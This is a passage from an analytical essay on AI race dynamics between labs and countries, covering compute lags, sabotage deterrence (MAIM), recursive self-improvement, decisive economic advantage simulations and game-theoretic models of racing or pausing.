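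The strike model's most severe case destroys 90% of a country's compute and then 90% of the new chips that come online each month, while production is also down. Even without the drop in production, these attacks would hold the country's compute at a tenth of its normal level. Under the basic formula, the delay approaches ln(10)/g, or 25 months if compute would otherwise have tripled each year. A single 90% loss with deliveries on schedule delays the country by at most 4.4 months. Most of the delay therefore comes from repeating the attacks, which would require continuing a war.

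### How concentration changes k

If a developer divides its chips equally among n sites and loses m sites, the fraction of its compute that remains, k, is 1 − m/n. A leader that starts with twice its rival's compute, divided equally among two or more sites, can lose half the sites and still match its rival.

Suppose each site has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. A leader with a single site has a 10% chance of losing everything. If it divides the same chips among ten sites, the chance of losing more than half is about one in 7,000, although the average loss is the same.

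Data centre failures in a war are correlated. AWS divides each region into availability zones so that a customer can survive the loss of one, but in Bahrain a second zone failed the month after the first. Protection therefore depends on the distance between sites as well as their number. The UAE is also considering building data centres underground to protect them, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

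Labs differ considerably in how much of their compute is at a single site. At the end of 2025, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 39% of Anthropic's compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. If a power failure had closed it for good, Anthropic would have kept 61% of its compute (k = 0.61). It would have been set back by up to 1.7 months if other deliveries had stayed on schedule, or up to 5.5 months if its growth had shrunk in proportion. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, held about 14% of OpenAI's compute, and losing it would have left OpenAI with 1.26 times Anthropic's compute.

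Countries are much better protected than labs against the loss of a single site. The largest site in the world held just over 2% of global compute at the end of 2025. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's explorer hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so more than half is elsewhere. But the record for a single site has been doubling every seven months, and new capacity worldwide every nine, which suggests that the largest sites' share is growing. Developers accept this concentration because large sites make it easier to train more capable models.

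The Gulf states host too small a share of the world's AI data centres to affect the race much. According to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), the region would probably never have hosted more than about 10% of them. If the Gulf proves unsuitable, its investors can fund data centres elsewhere, provided they still have the money after the war. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have threatened Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction for OpenAI. Its first 250,000 H100-equivalents, due in December 2026, would be about 5% of OpenAI's compute if that compute tripled over the year. Losing them would set OpenAI back by sixteen days at most. By 2028 the planned site would be about 13% of OpenAI's compute, and losing it would set the company back by up to six weeks.

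### Delaying a rival and winning

Some strategists argue that the threat of sabotage could prevent a race. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that tried to build superintelligence alone would expect its rivals to disable the project. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the argument that states will fear for their survival if a rival gets superintelligence first, and will therefore use force to prevent that.

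A follower has to do more than disable some of the leader's chips to win, and the leader can strike back. If the leader's compute falls to a fraction kL of what it was and the follower's to kF, the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's goes from r to r·kL/kF. When both sides lose the same share, the ratio doesn't change and both finish later. With a tenth of America's compute, China would have to destroy 90% of America's and lose none of its own just to match it. China uses its compute well, and its lag of six and a half months corresponds to an effective ratio of 3.6. Even at that ratio, it would have to destroy 72%. It would also lose new American models to copy.

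The strike model's author considers such an attack by China almost infeasible, because China would need to destroy far more sites than the United States would, and damage to the supply of Nvidia chips would also slow Chinese labs. Even an American attack would involve striking several dozen sites in a country with nuclear weapons.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that a race to superintelligence could produce confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, because the rules would be much less clear. MAIM's supporters propose to reduce that danger with an escalation ladder that starts with small, covert disruption and moves to open attacks only if that fails. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that the upper rungs include attacks on assets unrelated to AI. Threatening such attacks means threatening to punish a rival as well as to stop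 its project, and it is hard to judge whether the punishment would be enough when nobody knows how much superintelligence is worth. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if labs became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

An attacker may also misjudge how much it has destroyed. The top of ChinaTalk's range for China's compute is 1.7 times its central estimate. If the upper figure was right, an attacker who destroyed 90% of the central estimate would have destroyed only a little over half of China's compute. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, since Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more while concealing its strengths and weaknesses. Losing a cluster that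 large would do more damage, but secrecy makes it harder to identify the clusters that matter. *Against racing to AGI* describes how a state might risk nuclear war by attacking the wrong data centre in the mistaken belief that a rival was training its best model there. As algorithms and distributed training improve, a project may not need a large data centre at all.

A state that fears a rival's superintelligence might still value a few years' delay, even if it had no prospect of winning. But the delay would come when cooperation was least likely. The country under attack would probably move its research into hardened, secret sites under military control, and would have more reason to use whatever it built against the attacker. If the attacker wanted the time for safety research, less of that research might get done worldwide than before. The strike model's author therefore thinks physical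 attacks are a poor basis for a lasting stalemate, but that milder threats, such as cyberattacks or economic sanctions, might work. How much those would delay a project is still unknown.

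## Growth that speeds up as a project grows

In most of the calculations so far, a project's growth rate has not depended on its size. It could if AI systems do much of the research, because a project with better systems would then improve them faster. The leader's advantage in size would keep growing, but its lead in months could stay the same.

### One law, two starting points

Suppose that two projects both grow according to

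dY/dt = f(Y),

where Y is a project's size, such as its effective compute, and f gives the yearly increase at each size. The law contains no calendar date and nothing about the rival. If the leader is at Y_L today and the follower at Y_F, the follower reaches the leader's present size after

∫ dY/f(Y) years, integrating from Y_F to Y_L.

From there it repeats the leader's path, so for any f that keeps both projects growing, it reaches every later size the same number of years after the leader.

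The ratio between the two sizes, however, depends on the growth rate. Its logarithm is the leader's growth rate added up over the lag. At a steady growth rate the ratio stays constant, as with two labs that both triple their compute every year. The ratio rises when growth accelerates, because the same number of years contains more growth, and falls when growth slows.

In hyperbolic growth, f(Y) = kY², so a project that is twice as large also has twice the percentage growth rate. Its size after t years is

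Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its size at the start. Let the leader start at 2 and the follower at 1, with k = 0.1 per year. The table compares this with two other laws that give the same five-year lag. In one, both projects grow 15% a year, and in the other, both add 0.2 a year.

| Year | Leader's size, hyperbolic | Follower's size, hyperbolic | Ratio, hyperbolic | Ratio, 15% a year | Ratio, 0.2 added a year |
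|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 4.9 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 | 2 | 1.5 |

Under hyperbolic growth, the leader's first doubling takes 2.5 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. By year 4.9 the leader is 51 times as large as the follower. But the follower reaches a size of 2 in year 5 and a size of 100 in year 9.9, both five years after the leader did.

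The formula makes the leader infinitely large in year 5, so something has to stop the growth before then. If both projects stop growing at a size of 100, the leader is 51 times as large as the follower in year 4.9 and ten times as large in year 9. The follower catches up in year 9.9.

In a race to a fixed target, then, acceleration changes how much the winner can do with its five-year lead, but not who wins or how long that lead is.

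### Is AI research speeding itself up yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would accelerate by itself, with no growth in staff or compute. Better algorithms affect the pace of further improvement in two ways. They make the next improvement directly easier or harder to find, and they produce more capable AI, which helps with the research. Progress accelerates by itself if

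d + c·m > 1.

Here d is the percentage change in the pace of improvement that comes directly from a one percent improvement in algorithms, m is the percentage gain in AI capability from the same improvement, and c is the percentage gain in the pace of research from one percent more capability. If the sum d + mc equals 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, growth slows. In the hyperbolic example the sum would be 2.

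In most industries d is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find, so whether growth speeds up depends on how much AI helps research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for this to happen, one extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. From AI engineers' reports of their own speed-up, they estimate that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. The feedback through AI is therefore about three fifths as strong as it needs to be, although it has been getting stronger.

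This is a rough estimate, and some of the data it needs aren't public, such as how much compute each lab uses to run AI systems for its own research. Any acceleration could also be brief. If AI speeds up only some kinds of work, the others soon limit overall progress. Some kinds of work also have little room for improvement. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient.

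Rapid progress alone doesn't settle the question either, as Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains. Burtsev's test is a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = χa/σ.

The number a measures how much a gain in AI capability raises research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing and engineering, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In Burtsev's basic model, buying more chips speeds up a lab's progress but doesn't change R.

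The time between generations also limits growth. However many chips a lab has, an improvement can't compound faster than ln(R)/τ a year, where τ is the number of years before the improvement leads to a better research tool. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the benefit takes at least ten months to double.

Burtsev also shows that a group of labs can pass the threshold even if none of them would alone. Suppose each of two labs has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gets another 0.4 from the other lab's. Their combined number is 1.1, so progress speeds up at both labs as long as they keep learning from each other. Each lab's growth then depends on the other lab as well as its own size, so the constant-lag result no longer holds.

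### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The growth of whole economies might also speed up. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce over 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. Today a country can't simply turn its output into more workers, but AGI and robots would let it do so. More output would pay for more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would keep getting faster. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

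If each country followed the same hyperbolic law and none of them traded or copied, the largest would eventually dwarf the others. How soon would depend on its initial lead. Under this law, 1/Y, where Y is a country's output, falls by the same amount k each year for every country. The follower's 1/Y therefore always exceeds the leader's by a constant, c, and the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's is 1 + c·Y_L, where Y_L is the leader's output. A country that starts with twice its rival's output has to grow 99-fold to become a hundred times as large as its rival. A bloc that starts with 51% of world output against 49% has to grow about 2,400-fold to reach the same ratio. If growth reached a limit before then, the bloc's narrow majority would never become overwhelming.

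Davidson's first objection is that countries trade, so the largest trading bloc grows fastest, rather than the largest country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with each other, they would outgrow it. In the hyperbolic example, if American output starts at 1 and k is 0.1, the American share would fall from 25% to under 5% within three years. A country or bloc can outgrow the rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output.

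That condition is demanding but plausible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

A second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson finds this objection less convincing. Even if a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, the United States could still have more than half of the remaining world output, and at such growth rates it would soon recover. It could also end trade gradually, or threaten to end it to negotiate terms that let it keep growing faster than its partners.

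The objection Davidson takes most seriously is diffusion. The leader has to discover each technology, while others can copy it. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, because it is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid many profitable sales.

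Davidson also considers whether members of a winning bloc would fear that some of them might later do the same to the rest. A shared ideology or binding commitments could reassure them, and within a single country, the government could prevent a split.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try. Davidson is least sure about whether anyone would make the effort or whether it would work.

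Even a successful leader would eventually reach the limits of technology, and the others would then catch up, as in the example where both projects stop at 100. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space first. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy. A country that had 90% of world output when it gained access to the rest of that energy could claim 90% of it and keep that share.

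A single company would find this harder, but Davidson considers it possible. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI owns $1 trillion of machines and factories. If these doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson has separately estimated a doubling time of about one year shortly after AGI. At that speed, the company would need more than eight and a half years to overtake the rest of the world, and it would have to keep its monopoly throughout.

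### Leads in ideas and leads in months

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, now director of the AI Futures Project, argued that one project could gain the power to take over the world even if AI progress was gradual and many rivals shared in it. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. By this reasoning, a country thirty years ahead of all the others could have conquered them. If AI speeds up progress 10 to 100 times, a lead of four months to three years should be enough, and technology companies often have leads of that length.

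The leader also had to keep its lead for several years. Kokotajlo imagined projects that publish some of their ideas and keep others secret. The project with the most secret ideas can use more ideas than any rival, so it discovers more and moves further ahead. Leaks and spying wouldn't speed up nearly as much as research, because they depend on people. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would gain such an advantage at over 30% if progress was gradual but this fast.

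Critics replied that a project hoarding its ideas gives up the income from selling them. It might run on investors' money for a few years, as some AI companies have. But in a rapidly growing economy, rivals that sold their technology would soon have far more to spend.

Kokotajlo later found a different mistake, which was to treat a lead in ideas as a lead in time, and withdrew part of the argument. The constant-lag result is like two identical cars speeding up on a ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows while the gap in time stays at three seconds. But most of a leading project's progress may come from ideas that everyone can use, which act like a strong wind behind both cars. The distance between the cars then grows only slightly while both go much faster, so the gap in seconds shrinks.

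For example, suppose the world publishes 90 useful ideas a year and the leader adds ten secret ones. After ten years, the leader is 100 ideas ahead of a follower that has only the published ones, and the follower needs thirteen months to gain that many. If all research then speeds up tenfold, a year later the leader is 200 ideas ahead, but the follower gains 900 a year and is less than three months behind.

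Kokotajlo still believed that a short lead could be decisive and that such leads are common, but no longer thought the leader would probably keep one. The revised argument leaves open whether power depends on the lead in time or the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo agreed that a reader might be right to suggest ideas as the better measure. If so, the shrinking lead in time matters less, because the leader in the example still doubled its lead in ideas.

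Theft could shorten the lag further. One objection to assuming a constant lag is that AI may become very good at stealing model weights and research secrets. In the hyperbolic example, suppose that in year 4 the follower steals everything the leader had six months earlier. The ratio falls from 6 to 1.5, and the lag from five years to six months. But by year 4.9 the leader is again six times as large, so one theft helps the follower for less than a year, and it would have to keep stealing, faster each time, to stay close.

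Kokotajlo expects theft to become harder, because few people or none will know the secrets once AI systems do the research, and a leader with better AI should be able to defend itself against hackers. He also expects that reverse engineering a new product will still take months, by which time the product may be obsolete. Davidson replied that followers will have AI too, perhaps bought from the leader, and that copying a finished product should speed up at least as much as inventing one. By the end of the exchange, they disagreed mainly about how good the follower's AI would be and how quickly factories could multiply.

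China's present lag of about half a year corresponds to an effective compute ratio of 3.6. Davidson estimates that the same lag would correspond to a ratio of about a million if AI research sped up as much as it does in *AI 2027*.

### RAND's model of a decisive economic advantage

In these arguments, feedback widens a gap and diffusion closes it. Sytsma (2026) combines both in a model of two competing economies in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which the leader's gains lead to further gains, so that the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter.

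The model follows three gaps between the leader and the follower, all measured in logarithms. The technology gap, x, describes how good their AI is, the deployment gap, z, how widely they want to use it, and the hardware gap, h, how much capacity they have to run it. The gaps change according to

dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h.

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. The income gap, y, equals the technology gap plus the gap in AI in use if investment responds quickly. Otherwise, it grows towards that total more slowly. The table explains the other symbols.

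| Symbol | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Whether the technology gap feeds on itself (positive) or closes through copying (negative) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How quickly the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How quickly the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much a country's AI improves through being used | 0 to 1 |
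| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a lack of hardware restrains use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The follower's lag can stay constant even when λx is positive. This happens if both economies follow the same law and their growth rates rise by a constant percentage each year. The logarithm of their ratio then grows at that same percentage. With λx at 0.5 and no other feedback, the follower could stay six months behind while the technology gap doubled every 1.4 years. Because the gap is a logarithm, doubling it turns a threefold advantage into a ninefold one.

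When hardware is plentiful, the gaps close after the head start ends only if

λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ.

If the first condition fails, the technology gap compounds faster than the deployment gap closes, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. If only the second fails, the cause is a "development flywheel", in which wider use improves the technology and better technology leads to wider use. The flywheel can widen the gap even while the follower copies much of what the leader does.

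When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, the conditions become

λx + λh + μ < 0 and λx·(λh + μ) > β·μ.

The leader's higher income now pays for more hardware, which lets it use more AI and learn more from it, raising its income further. Slow investment delays the effect on incomes, but it can't turn a widening gap into a closing one when hardware is plentiful.

### When a shortage of hardware protects the leader

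Sytsma refers to five archetypes that illustrate the model, but lists only four in the table. In each, investment responds quickly and the leader starts six months ahead. In the "scaling wall", advantages fade quickly and feedback is weak. The "stable gap" has moderate values throughout. The "development flywheel" combines rapid copying with very strong learning from use. In the "intelligence explosion", λx is positive.

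Over twenty years, the first leads back to parity and the second to a lasting but limited gap. The other two lead to similarly extreme differences in income. The rates below, calculated from Sytsma's parameters and equations, show how fast the gaps eventually grow or shrink.

| Archetype | Yearly change in the gaps if hardware is unlimited | Yearly change with the archetype's own hardware |
|---|---|---|
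| Scaling wall | −18% | −22% |
| Stable gap | +13% | −2% |
| Development flywheel | +70% | +15% |
| Intelligence explosion | +14% | +14% |

In the stable gap, only a shortage of hardware keeps the leader from pulling further and further ahead. Without the shortage, β·ρ would be 0.08, well above the 0.0225 that copying and saturation can offset. The shortage makes the gap shrink by 2% a year instead, so half of it remains after 32 years. In the intelligence explosion, the leader builds hardware faster than it needs to, so hardware never limits its growth.

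In the flywheel, the same shortage can come to protect the leader. It slows the leader's growth from 70% a year to 15%, but the follower faces a shortage too and has less money to end it. If the leader has a hundred times the follower's income, spending a tenth of the leader's income on hardware would mean spending ten times the follower's entire income.

Whether scarcity restrains or protects the leader therefore depends on how much of its extra income it spends on hardware. When the gap is stable, μ is 0.05, or about 5% of national income by Sytsma's calibration. If that share rose above roughly 6.4%, the gap would start to grow again. The leader would have turned the shortage into an advantage by building faster, without any improvement in how well its AI learns.

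### Four thousand simulations

Nobody knows the real values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma simulated 4,000 combinations, drawing each value independently and at random from its range. The runs cover four lengths of head start and two speeds of investment, with 500 runs for each pairing. Sytsma counted the runs in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. If they start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to get that far ahead.

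| Length of head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Just over half of the runs (2,024) reached the hundredfold gap. In about a fifth of the runs, the two economies were converging, and this share hardly changed with the length of the head start. In the rest, they were diverging, but so slowly that on average the leader's income was only about 30% higher after twenty years.

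An intelligence explosion occurred in 1,942 (96%) of the 2,024 extreme cases. Another 80 came from reinvestment in hardware, and only two came from the flywheel alone, because a growing flywheel usually runs short of hardware and then depends on investment. In a shorter article with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to reach the hundredfold gap is about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

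The "just over half" result depends heavily on the range for λx. Five eighths of that range is above zero, so in about 2,500 runs the technology gap feeds on itself by assumption. Of these, 78% reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who gave a positive λx only a one-in-ten chance would expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time.

The upper limit of 0.5 is mostly a guess. Sytsma assumes that automated research quadruples the speed of software progress, that half of software progress counts towards the quality of a country's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after copying. For now, Cunningham and colleagues' estimate and how much Chinese labs copy both suggest a λx of zero or less.

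Some of the head starts in the simulations are also very large. At the top of the ranges, a two-year advantage in technology and deployment would raise the leader's relative income about 55-fold before any feedback. The simulations are better evidence about which mechanisms can produce dominance than about how likely it is.

The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that it reliably does what its owners want. Sytsma finds that a decisive advantage can still occur if AI replaces people only partly, but its size and timing change. Each economy in the model produces a single good, and there are no third countries or alliances. The parameters are also fixed, so the follower doesn't try harder to copy the leader as it falls further behind. If it did, Sytsma notes, some of the gaps that grow without limit in the model would level off, though perhaps only after becoming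 very large.

### Acting early and acting forcefully

Sytsma then repeated the runs that reached the hundredfold gap, but let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy prevented the hundredfold gap within twenty years.

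| Policy | Strength | Prevented, with an intelligence explosion | Prevented, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial does little against an intelligence explosion because it leaves most of the feedback in place. Medium denial subtracts 0.04 from λx, which can be as high as 0.5 in these runs. Where growth depends on hardware and learning from use, the same policy weakens several links at once. In the flywheel archetype, it cuts the rate at which the gaps grow from 15% a year to under 6%. The percentages in the last column come from only about 80 runs.

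Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The simulations support this best for intelligence explosions, where strong denial prevents about 25% of extreme outcomes if the follower starts early but 11.5% if it starts at a fivefold gap. Without an explosion, force seems to matter at least as much as timing. Strong denial works about equally well across the earlier starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial. A follower that can't tell which kind of growth it faces still has good reason to act early, because waiting doesn't help in either case.

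A follower may not be able to carry out full-stack denial, the policy that works best in the model. The policy resembles the American export controls on chips, but in those the leader restricts the follower. The United States depends much less on China for AI hardware than China does on the United States, so if China is the follower, it has fewer ways to impose such a policy.

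## When developers choose how hard to race

The calculations so far of who would finish first took each project's growth rate as given. But developers choose how many chips to buy, partly in response to each other. A follower that expects to lose may spend its money on something else, and a leader with no rival close behind may slow down. Economists modeled such choices in the 1980s for companies racing for a patent.

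### A race solved from the end

Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, gives a small example in which two players take turns to move towards a finishing line. On each turn a player can stay put at no cost, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4, so hurrying costs more per step. Only the first to finish gets a prize, worth between 6 and 7, and neither player recovers what it has spent.

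Backward induction solves the race by working out the last moves first. Suppose the leader is two steps from the finish and the follower is three. If the follower takes two steps, it pays 4 and is still one step away. The leader then pays 4 to take its last two steps together and wins, because the prize is worth more than that. Taking a single step would not help the follower either. The follower therefore spends nothing, even if it moves first, and the leader takes its two steps one at a time for a total of 2.

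Repeating the argument from further and further back gives the whole race.

| Leader's distance | Follower's distance | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 steps | 1–2 steps | whoever moves first |
| 1–2 | 3 or more | leader |
| 3–4 | 3–4 | whoever moves first |
| 3–4 | 5 or more | leader |
| 5 | 5 | whoever moves first |
| 5 | 6 or more | leader |
| 6 | 6 | whoever moves first |
| 6 | 7 or more | leader |
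| 7 or more | 7 or more | nobody starts |

A one-step lead decides the race when the leader has two, four or five steps left. When the leader has three left, a follower who moves first can sprint to within two steps of the finish, and the leader then gives up. In all of these cases, only one player spends anything.

The loser gives up because the winner could speed up, which works only if the winner can afford to. If both players are three steps from the finish, the first to move wins by spending a total of 3, but it might have to spend 5 if challenged. If its lenders will lend it no more than 3, it can never take two steps at once and its rival can beat it by spending 5, so it doesn't start. In the same way, a lab's access to credit can matter even if the lab never uses it.

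Osborne's race simplifies the one in Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), where players can also differ in how much they value the prize, how patient they are, and how efficiently they turn money into progress. In that model, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects its pace only in the first stage, if at all.

In this model, which player is ahead depends on how much each values the prize as well as how far each is from the finish. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, gives an example where progress rises with a constant power of spending. If that power is one half and both players are equally patient, a player that values the prize four times as much can start twice as far away and still be level with its rival. A government that badly wants to win could therefore discourage a company that has more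 chips. Vickers also finds that a player has an advantage if its only aim is to stop its rival from winning, which may describe some governments better than wanting the prize itself.

### How a follower gets back into the race

In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that the chance of a lucky win isn't enough to keep a follower in the race. In their simplest model, the market can support one research programme but not two, and a company's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. A follower could therefore win by luck, but it would always be less likely to win than the leader. If both companies carried on, the leader would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever its rival does. The follower would then have to quit, and because it can foresee this, it never starts, however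 small the leader's head start.

Dividing the research into stages changes this. If the research requires a preliminary invention, the follower may make it first by luck and become the favourite, and the former leader may then drop out. So both companies may compete at the start even though the market can't support two programmes to the end.

Hidden progress also lets a follower overtake. In another of their models, both companies choose their pace simultaneously and see each other's choice only afterwards. With Osborne's costs and a prize of 20, suppose the leader has one step left and the follower two. If the leader were certain to take one step, the follower could take two and tie, which would give it an even chance of the prize. The leader therefore has to vary its pace unpredictably. In equilibrium, the leader pays for two steps 60% of the time, and the follower takes two steps 30% of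 the time and gives up otherwise. They tie in 12% of races, so the follower wins 6% of them. If the leader could see the follower's move in time to respond, the follower would never win.

A company two or more steps behind drops out at once, since it can't catch up before the leader finds out. Fudenberg and colleagues show that halving the delay in information halves the lead that makes a follower quit. With no delay, any lead makes the follower quit.

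Vickers combined chance and stages in a model of a race where both players can see each other's progress and adjust their effort. Effort is the rate at which a player completes stages, its cost rises with the square of that rate, and the prize is worth 1. Vickers gives the efforts and the 80% figure below, and the other probabilities follow from the efforts.

| Stages left, leader–follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
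|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 1–2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1–3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% |
| 2–2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 50% |
| 2–3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 77% |
| 3–3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |

Players try hardest when they are level and near the end. When the leader has one stage left and the follower has two, their combined spending is less than a quarter of what it is when both have one left. The follower stays in because it still has some chance, but it slows down more than the leader does, so the lead tends to grow. Harris and Vickers found the same pattern in the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where the leader makes the greater effort and both players try harder as the gap narrows.

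### The same choices with chips

If a follower orders enough hardware to double its compute, and the leader sees the order and doubles its own compute on the same day, the ratio between them doesn't change. The follower still loses, although both finish up to 7.6 months sooner if compute triples yearly. A visible lead therefore discourages followers from investing when the leader has the money and the suppliers to match any increase.

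A jump that goes unanswered for a while is worth more. Let the follower multiply its compute by k today, and let the leader do the same after a delay of L years. The leader starts with r times the follower's compute, and everyone's grows at the rate g. The follower passes the leader in cumulative operations only if L is longer than the deadline for a jump worked out earlier. It then stays ahead until

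(1/g) · ln[(k − 1)(r·e^(gL) − 1) / (k(r − 1))] years

after its jump. For a doubling by Anthropic at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had 1.46 times its compute, the deadline is 6.8 months. If OpenAI noticed at once but waited nine months for its chips, Anthropic would be ahead from 6.8 to about 10 months after the jump. If OpenAI took another three months to notice, Anthropic would stay ahead until month 14. Outside those months OpenAI would win anyway.

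Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, and big chip contracts often appear in company filings. Better methods and unreleased models are easier to conceal. So when a developer adds many more chips, a rival's response is delayed mostly by the wait for its own chips to be delivered, but the rival may not notice a big improvement in algorithms until a product comes out.

A prize for second place also keeps followers in the race. If the second player to finish Osborne's race also got 4, a player three steps from the end could spend 3 to finish and make a profit of 1, even if it was sure to come second. An AI developer that finishes second has a similar prize, because it still has models to sell.

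### Two states that can race or pause

In the patent races, a player that drops out saves money. In several papers from 2026, players have a different reason to stop, which is that racing might destroy everyone.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states, a front-runner and a laggard. Each chooses once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of what it builds, and one that wins after pausing has none. The front-runner's chance of winning, if both make the same choice, is

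P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures how uncertain the result is. Racing against a state that has paused improves the odds further. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a loss of control costs both states C.

If the laggard pauses, the front-runner is better off pausing too when

C ≥ (W/u) · (1 − e^(−u/σ)) · (1 − P) − 1,

where u is the 15% risk. If the laggard races, the front-runner still pauses when

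C ≥ ((1 − u)·W/u) · (e^(u/σ) − 1) · (1 − P) − 1.

The laggard's conditions are the same, with P in place of 1 − P. The table gives the results for a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

| A state pauses if C is at least | States level | Front-runner 88% likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| Front-runner, if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | 0 |
| Front-runner, if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
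| Laggard, if the front-runner pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Laggard, if the front-runner races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

A lead makes the front-runner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing, the reverse of Osborne's race. Suppose both states think losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2). If they are level, they could both pause or both race, depending on how much they trust each other. If one is well ahead, it pauses and the other races. At C = 5, a clear lead means they no longer need to trust each other to pause, because the front-runner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then does better to pause too.

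More uncertainty about the winner makes pausing easier. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the highest threshold for evenly matched states from 8.9 to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one of the two states always gets it, so σ can only measure doubt about which state that will be.

The result depends most on the assumption that pausing makes a later win completely safe. In the model, racing also has no downside except the shared danger, which is why even a state with no hope of winning keeps racing. The states choose only once, so neither can respond to the other's move. The paper argues that governments are placing a higher value on C, citing open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. These show more concern, but not that any government values control several times as much as victory.

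### Two companies that can slow down or stop

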